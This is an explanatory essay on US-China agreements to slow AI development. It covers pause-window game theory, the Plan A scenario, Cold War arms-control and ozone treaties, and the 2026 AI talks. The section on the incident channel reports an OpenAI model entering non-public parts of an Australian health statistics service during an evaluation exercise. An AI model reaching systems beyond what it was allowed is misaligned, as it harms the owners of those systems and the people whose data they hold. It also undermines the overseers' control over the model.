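When monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause sets the limit at month 31.8. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the follower could catch up in only 4.4 months. No agreement could begin at the baseline cost of inspection. At half that cost, the shortest workable window is 3.45 months, and an agreement could begin. Cheap inspection would therefore become essential if the United States relaxed its chip controls to win China's agreement.

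### How far to trust the dates

Gan says that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative. Among the inputs that the paper varies one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most, but the assumed danger matters even more.

The payoffs above assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. The simulation that supplies the catch-up times gives an 80 percent chance if both race. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation then works until month 10.4. With a milder simulation, in which racing carries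 a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the top of the scale first, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. Cheating would therefore gain the follower nothing in this example unless a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks or weapons.

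The leader might cheat too. Gan mostly assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cheating would start to pay at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, which makes agreement look easier than it would be. But countries in the model decide only once, while real governments could make each renewal depend on past behavior, which should help them cooperate.

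The dates are therefore not forecasts. The argument that the window shrinks is much more solid, because it depends only on the compute available to a cheater growing while the frontier stands still.

### A cap on compute growth

The countries could stop the window from shrinking by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. Gan does not report this case, but the paper's equations give approximate figures for it. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, cooperation would last until about month 41, past the end of the 36-month pause. If compute didn't grow at all, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted.

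A cap on chip production would be one of the easier limits to verify, since there are so few chip factories to watch. It would also make later inspections easier, because the more chips the world has, the larger the share inspectors must account for to rule out a secret project of a given size.

The cap appears to have no downside in Gan's model because safety research there does not benefit from more total compute. Real safety research probably would, and customers would also go without the extra chips. Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose more from a cap than from a pause that let them keep building. Better algorithms could also shorten the window without any new chips.

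### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario of what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

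Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, describes how it would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of new chips, find about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides audit. Until 2035, companies keep training better models under a limit that the two governments raise together. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside secure data centers. Alexander argues against waiting much longer than a decade or two because the deal could collapse, a hidden project could succeed, or training a dangerous system could become cheap enough for a university.

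A five-year pause is far longer than any of the times in Gan's table. But Plan A has compute growing more slowly by then, by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, whereas Gan assumes a factor of 4. Under Gan's equations, cooperation would hold for about 41 of the pause's 60 months if compute grew by a factor of 2 a year. At the middle rate, about 1.6, it would hold for about 64 months, just longer than the pause.

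Two features of Plan A make that result too optimistic. The plan requires companies to publish their training methods, so China would probably no longer be six months behind. If the two countries were level and a year's worth of full-speed progress counted as decisive, cheating at the middle rate would pay off after about 44 months. Plan A also pauses at the top of Gan's scale, where AI systems make research ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same chips, so a cheat could do a great deal of damage in a much shorter time.

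However, Gan assumes that a cheat can use its whole research program, but under Plan A it could use only the chips it had hidden, and that stock would not grow with the rest of the world's compute. In Gan's equations, a follower with 1.5 percent of its chips would need about 33 months to catch up, and that time would not shrink during the pause. Alexander reports the team's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is a more demanding goal than catching up. If inspectors can find nearly all the chips, the window may be long enough even for a five-year pause.

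*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that a competent secret Chinese project could probably divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. It puts the risk that some secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force a response, at around 20 percent. The post treats failure of the deal itself as the bigger concern, citing a co-author's estimate of a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

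### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Plan A's growing stock of chips would make a breakdown dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives a smaller speedup, but it would still shorten a year to less than four days by 2040.

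Inspectors couldn't rely on a response window of a few days, so Plan A adds a more drastic deterrent, mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centers. Both would then fall back on reserves of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

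Destroying the cheat's chips stops the race, which deals with a problem in Gan's model, where a government that fears a race too much won't answer cheating by joining one. But the threat to destroy them has its own credibility problem, which worries Forethought most. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could leave both countries' data centers intact and race. Destruction would not even restore the balance if the United States had already copied its best models somewhere safe. Fear of retaliation, which prevents the attack in nuclear deterrence, could here prevent China from responding to the cheating.

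The strikes would also do enormous economic damage. A cheater with working chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild, so the other side would have to destroy those too. By the late 2030s, they might make up most of the economy. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to carry out the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

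*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous AI advance might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, an American and a Chinese regulator disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they compromise. Governments would reasonably hesitate to expose their economies to each other on those terms. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design.

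Forethought leans toward banning new chips and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software, the reverse of Plan A. If this turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas destroying valuable existing chips would be much harder. The drawback is that a secret project can copy a leaked algorithm but not a data center, which is why Plan A favors making progress through compute. Plan A also favors having spare chips so that companies can use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text.

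Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. For an agreement between governments that expect each other to cheat, limiting the chips seems better to me, because it leaves more time to respond and does not depend on a threat that nobody may want to carry out.

### How an agreement should end

A slowdown agreement is easier to sign if governments know how it will end. Finke assumes a cap on training compute and separates the conditions for raising it from those for ending the agreement. A good condition would reflect whether the danger had fallen, be easy to verify, leave governments some control over their own policy, and have worked in earlier treaties.

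An agreement could end on a fixed date, which is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with its verdict and would be less willing to sign if they had to accept it. An agreement could also relax its limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

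Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on them by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country that left earlier because of extraordinary circumstances would have to give four months' notice.

A right to leave makes a government more willing to sign, especially since its view of AI may change faster than its view of most other subjects. A government that changes its mind can also leave instead of cheating, and the others would much prefer four months' warning to a secret project. But governments can rely less on an agreement that anyone can leave. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

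The treaties that Finke surveys mostly regulate how a single country may leave, and none specifies what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to speed up. But cheating also becomes less useful near the end of a pause, since the other side will soon restart anyway. This favors several short terms over one long one, with stricter inspection each time. Gan similarly suggests an earlier restart or a detection standard that tightens as the window shrinks. Inspectors might need to catch a breach within a year at first, but within five months by the end of the second year.

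How long an agreement lasts also depends on whether it ends or continues by default. Under Finke's terms, the agreement ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so the government least worried about AI can end it by refusing. If the limits stayed in place until everyone agreed to lift them, the most worried government could keep them by refusing, and the least worried one would probably not sign.

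## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Governments have often bargained over dangerous technology with countries they distrusted. Five agreements signed between 1968 and 1987 are useful comparisons. Four of them limited weapons, and the fifth, the Montreal Protocol, limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Agreement | Who mattered most | What they gave up | How others checked | Effect on outsiders | Length of talks | Did it hold? |
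|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The two superpowers and every country able to build a bomb | Nuclear weapons, except for five countries that already had them | International inspectors at declared nuclear sites | Limits on nuclear exports | About 3 years | Mostly; nine countries now have the weapons |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Nationwide missile defenses | Satellites | None | 2.5 years | For 30 years, despite a Soviet breach |
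| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Biological weapons | No inspections | None | Under 3 years | No; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | None; China kept building such missiles | 7 years, with a break | For about 20 years; it ended in 2019 |
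| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few producing countries and companies | CFCs and similar chemicals | National reports on production and trade | A ban on trade in the chemicals | 9 months, after a framework treaty in 1985 | Yes, with some smuggling and illegal production |

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

A few chemical companies made most CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance, which collects examples of fast social change, the American company DuPont made a quarter of the world's supply. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) recounts how DuPont and its British rival ICI first opposed an international treaty and later supported one. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) attributes DuPont's role largely to its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, DuPont faced the threat of regulation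 at home, and international rules offered it new and more profitable markets for other chemicals.

A company that expects limits at home has a reason to want the same limits abroad. If Congress restricted frontier AI, American developers might lobby for a deal with China. But unlike DuPont, they would have no replacement product to sell.

The treaty's design also helped. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because there is no world government to enforce it. Each country must do better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. That requires penalties that the other parties would actually impose. The more a country could gain by staying out or cheating, the larger the penalty must be, but large penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat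 is hard to believe. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) contrasts the Kyoto Protocol, which relied mainly on a penalty that countries had to impose on themselves, with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-parties. The Montreal Protocol's *Article 4* (UNEP) required each party to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties as of January 1990. The threat was believable because carrying it out would help the parties by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett reports that the parties never had to use the ban.

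Poor countries had a further reason to join, because rich ones paid their costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. When Russia threatened to break its commitments, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to dissuade it. By 2009, according to the WTO, every country had ratified the protocol.

An AI agreement could copy the trade ban by denying chips to countries that stayed outside. The signatories would have a similar reason to carry out the threat, since AI companies might otherwise move to those countries. The threat is less useful between the two main parties. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so it would have to offer to lift those restrictions instead of threatening to impose them.

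Barrett's work is more encouraging about cooperation between two countries than among many. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel that broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, where the last presidential election had been close. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat worked because it would have hurt only the offender.

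In theory, two countries that expect to keep dealing with each other, and care enough about the future, can sustain full cooperation even if they are free to renegotiate. Three countries may be too many to sustain it. For AI, the condition most likely to fail is that countries care enough about the future, because a country that expected a secret advance to be decisive wouldn't worry much about retaliation afterwards.

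Barrett also recommends splitting climate policy into separate agreements on different gases and industries, because a single treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. The same reasoning supports a separate agreement on AI chips, which inspectors can count, so that limits on chips would survive if limits on research failed.

### How the missile treaties ended

Rivals can sign the same treaty without sharing a motive. The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defense sites each, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A companion agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, a stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

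Better satellites made these agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman point out that talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964, when satellites could not yet verify compliance well enough.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the ABM Treaty did not allow. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989, then agreed to demolish the radar. The United States complained throughout but stayed in the treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties.

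When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, neither had a good missile defense to give up, and American planners thought an attacker could add missiles more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The treaty lasted until the United States decided that missile defense was worth having and Russia was too weak to object. If chips kept accumulating during an AI pause, similar pressure to withdraw would come much sooner.

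The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles. Many traveled on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so the treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty let each side monitor one of the other's missile plants. At the Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

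In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. It also complained that China, which was not bound by the treaty, had built a large arsenal of such missiles. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the whole Cold War arms control regime as having collapsed.

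The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, says Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In these cases, the United States did call out both violations, but its response fits the claim that it is reluctant to act. It took five years to leave the INF Treaty and never left the ABM Treaty over the radar.

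That patience did little harm, because one radar or a few missile battalions could not decide a war. But in Gan's main example, a government has at most 12 months to answer a secret AI advance. The parties to a slowdown would need to decide beforehand how to respond, since governments accustomed to arms control would react far too slowly.

### Inspected and uninspected bans

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason. Members that renounced the weapons received access to civilian nuclear technology and accepted inspections, while supplier countries restricted exports to the rest. Many members also relied on a superpower for protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built the weapons, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal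 in 2003.

The NPT suited both superpowers. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world. The United States and China would have a similar interest in keeping other countries from catching up in AI. However, the NPT let the leading countries keep their weapons and committed them only to pursuing disarmament in good faith, whereas an AI slowdown would have to restrain the leaders first.

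The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed too, then greatly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

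A huge forbidden program therefore survived for well over a decade in the country that American intelligence watched most closely. That is a bad precedent for a ban on AI research, which also needs little space and looks much like permitted work. The precedent matters less for large data centers, which are far easier to find than a germ laboratory. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it was not defenseless even though it had been deceived. It is unclear what would protect a country whose rival had secretly built superintelligence and could control it.

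### How rare arms control is

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare". Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count even includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections risk exposing military secrets. They find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

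Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only intrusive inspections could have verified a limit on aircraft. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

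A large data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but builders can finish one in months, and its chips can switch between civilian and military work much faster than any aircraft factory can.

Vaynman also explains why rivals sometimes reach agreements at unlikely moments. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. Political upheaval in the rival country can make that government less sure, and a closely inspected agreement then becomes worth the risk. Three months before the INF Treaty was ready to sign, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Distrust between Washington and Beijing therefore does not by itself rule out a deal.

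We can't tell from the rarity of agreements how often serious talks succeed, because nobody has counted the failures. People study signed treaties for decades, but far fewer remember that NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop numbers in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. All five cases in the table ended in a signed agreement, so they can show what helps an agreement last but not how likely talks are to produce one.

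In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the two sides never reached an agreement. Negotiations over an AI slowdown would closely resemble this case, because a leader in AI would also want inspections before concessions, and a follower might want the concessions first.

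Signed treaties can also be misleading evidence of cooperation. According to Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, a few environmental treaties succeed, but most change little about what countries do. Countries have an excellent record of complying with treaties, but one explanation is that they tend to sign those that require little of them.

### Technologies that people held back

Restraint without a treaty leaves even less evidence, which biases the record the other way. Grace tried to correct for this in her 2022 essay by listing valuable technologies that people slowed or did not pursue because of safety or ethical concerns. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

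She also gives an example of simple neglect. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that valuable inventions don't always arrive as soon as they can, but it has little bearing on AI, which already attracts enormous investment.

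A close precedent for an AI slowdown would involve someone who expected a large gain, feared that a rival would take it, and held back anyway. Most of Grace's examples lack at least one of these three elements.

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine might have been immensely valuable to patients, but the officials who blocked it had little to gain from approving it and no rival to fear.
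- Some countries held back from fracking, nuclear power or genetically modified crops while others went ahead. France banned fracking in 2011, for example, and the United States expanded it enormously. France gave up some money but could buy gas abroad, and its security did not depend on having its own wells.
- Almost every country avoids cloning people or editing the genes of babies, without a treaty between them. China imprisoned a scientist who did edit babies' genes. Grace notes that such techniques could make a country more competitive. But the benefits would take a generation to arrive, and few leaders plan that far ahead.

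The early history of genetic engineering is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar conference replaced the halt with safety rules in February 1975. These scientists badly wanted to do the experiments and were competing with one another, yet most of them waited. However, the halt lasted less than a year and involved a small community that depended on a few funders. Meanwhile, Soviet weapons scientists were secretly starting to work on the same techniques.

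Grace also lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but wonders whether these "just aren't useful". American officials did think biological weapons had little military value, which made them easy to renounce. Nuclear weapons are a stronger precedent, since many countries that could have built them didn't. South Korea abandoned a weapons program in the 1970s under American pressure, while keeping American protection. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so as the threats around it faded.

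Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They are much weaker evidence that two rivals would hold back a technology that both think will decide their security. Whether the examples count as precedents for AI therefore depends on what the leaders believe about it. A president who thought that superintelligence would probably kill its builders would see little value in it, and would not need a precedent to decide against building it.

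### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, whose Chatham House paper expects AI governance to follow a crisis, examine three earlier ones.

During the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood roughly how the crisis was spreading. Governments expanded an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

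In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to very little international governance because no international body had authority over the problem or a plan for it.

COVID-19 killed over 7 million people by the official count, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. Governments argued about where it came from and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that followed leaves out some important commitments and makes others non-binding.

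Strong international rules thus followed only one of the three crises. The paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, people trust the experts in the field, and suitable institutions already exist. An AI disaster could easily fail to meet these conditions. If an American company's system caused it, China might blame the United States, and the two countries could dispute the evidence, as they did with COVID-19. The less damaged country might also see a chance to pull ahead.

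Preparation clearly helped in other cases. The ozone talks could move quickly because 28 countries had met in Vienna in March 1985 and authorized negotiations on a protocol. That was two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. American officials also drafted an amendment on another group of chemicals, HFCs, years before governments adopted one in 2016. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments could negotiate through the existing International Atomic Energy Agency, and they adopted two conventions within five months.

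Those two conventions covered warning other countries of an accident and helping after one, but did not limit anyone's reactors. A crisis may therefore produce an agreement to share information about AI long before it produces one to slow down.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaties before a crisis. Governments would settle the main obligations and the technical language, divide the rest into parts they could match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. They would also agree on red lines that trigger particular responses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already supplies some of this for AI, but governments would still have to negotiate over it.

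The five agreements give more reason for hope than the crisis argument does. The ABM and INF treaties did not follow a disaster. The Montreal Protocol came after an alarming measurement, but before most of the skin cancers that scientists expected. Governments have acted to prevent expected harm when they believed the evidence and could accept limits without giving up too much. For AI, convincing tests that both governments had helped to design might partly take the place of a crisis in persuading them to act.

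### Where frontier AI fits

An AI slowdown agreement would share several features with the agreements that lasted. Two governments matter most, as in the missile treaties. Large data centers are visible. A few companies control the supply of chips, so the parties could put pressure on outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did. Losing control of AI would also endanger both sides, so each has some reason to want the other's restraint to be real.

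An AI slowdown also shares features with the agreements that failed. Military and civilian AI use the same equipment, which was the problem with limiting aircraft between the wars. Research is easy to hide, as it was in the Soviet biological program. The parties would also give up something they value highly and have no substitute for. An agreement limited to chips would most resemble the missile treaties, while a ban on research could fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did unless inspectors had real access.

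Time may be the most serious difference. The fastest of the five agreements took nine months of formal talks after years of preparation. The others took two to seven years. In Gan's scenario, negotiators who waited until AI had automated machine-learning engineering would have 18 months left, which is less time than the superpowers needed for any of the four weapons treaties.

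## What Washington and Beijing have done so far

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI again in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI and announced a channel for warning each other about accidents. Neither government has accepted any limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

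| Undertaking | Who announced it | How far it had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | China, in May | A first session in New York in September |
| Continue the talks, with another exchange by November | Both governments, in September | Technical-level contacts; no date announced as of November 17 |
| Open a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in September | No public rules on what to report or who would answer |
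| Keep humans involved in military decisions | The US Treasury secretary, in November | No published text or procedure |
| Slow AI development | Nobody | Both governments rejected the idea in September |

### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments had tried once before, when their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the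 American presidency changed hands.

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Kharon, a company that researches security risks, noted that the presidents issued no joint statement and that the White House's summary emphasized aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment.

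The talks took four months to arrange. In the meantime, the two governments took different positions on global rules. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The United States, as host of the G20 group of large economies, planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* reports that G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina on September 2 approved a statement warning against overly strict rules for AI. China signed it even though Xi had called for shared rules, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026).

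Amodei's September essay on pacing then called for a slowdown, and both governments rejected the idea on September 14. Trump argued that slowing down would help China catch up with American companies, according to Sedensky's AP report *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", as Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*.

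Talks continued despite the refusals. Two days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). In New York on September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

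Trade talks are a useful place to discuss AI because the officials there can offer something in return. But they kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so the US could not offer the concession China probably wants most in the one place where the two sides discussed AI.

Xi arrived in Washington on September 24. Late the next day, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".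 China's foreign ministry continued to call the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In the Chinese account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). In the more guarded American account, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

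A slowdown between two countries could avoid Kratsios's objection because it does not need a world regulator. It does need an agreed limit and inspectors, and an administration that dislikes "a globalist scheme of control" might also dislike foreign inspectors in American data centers. The objection would be a serious obstacle later, when the two governments had to bring in other countries.

### What an incident channel could do

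Press reports compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Two months later, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, what they would report, or what either government should do after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

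These details matter because an accident can look like an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during what OpenAI called an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. A quick warning could have eased that suspicion, but only if the company had first noticed the breach and told its own government. Australia, a close American ally, did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. So a channel between governments would also need rules requiring companies to report such incidents to their governments.

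A channel of this kind doesn't slow AI development or show that an agreement to slow it is close. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, nine years after the hotline.

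Bessent expected the November exchange to cover safety checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. Pre-release checks would be closer to a slowdown than anything the two governments have agreed to so far, because a developer whose system failed a check would have to delay its release. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

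### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, nine days before the next summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the subject "a work in progress" and said the two sides had talked at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers can rent.

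Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The clearest reported result was an agreement on military AI, which Bessent described the next day in an interview that Reuters covered (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. He then gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. An autonomous drone that picks its own target on a battlefield would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second.

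The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons than the Lima statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear ones, but it has a weaker basis. Both governments published the Lima statement, whereas Bessent's account of Shenzhen goes further than the Chinese foreign ministry's. In the ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

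BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a digest of financial news, claims that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim is probably best disregarded, because neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese ministry's account mentions such a deal. The digest also reported that the two sides had agreed to extend their trade truce past January, while Reuters expected the truce's future to depend on a later meeting.

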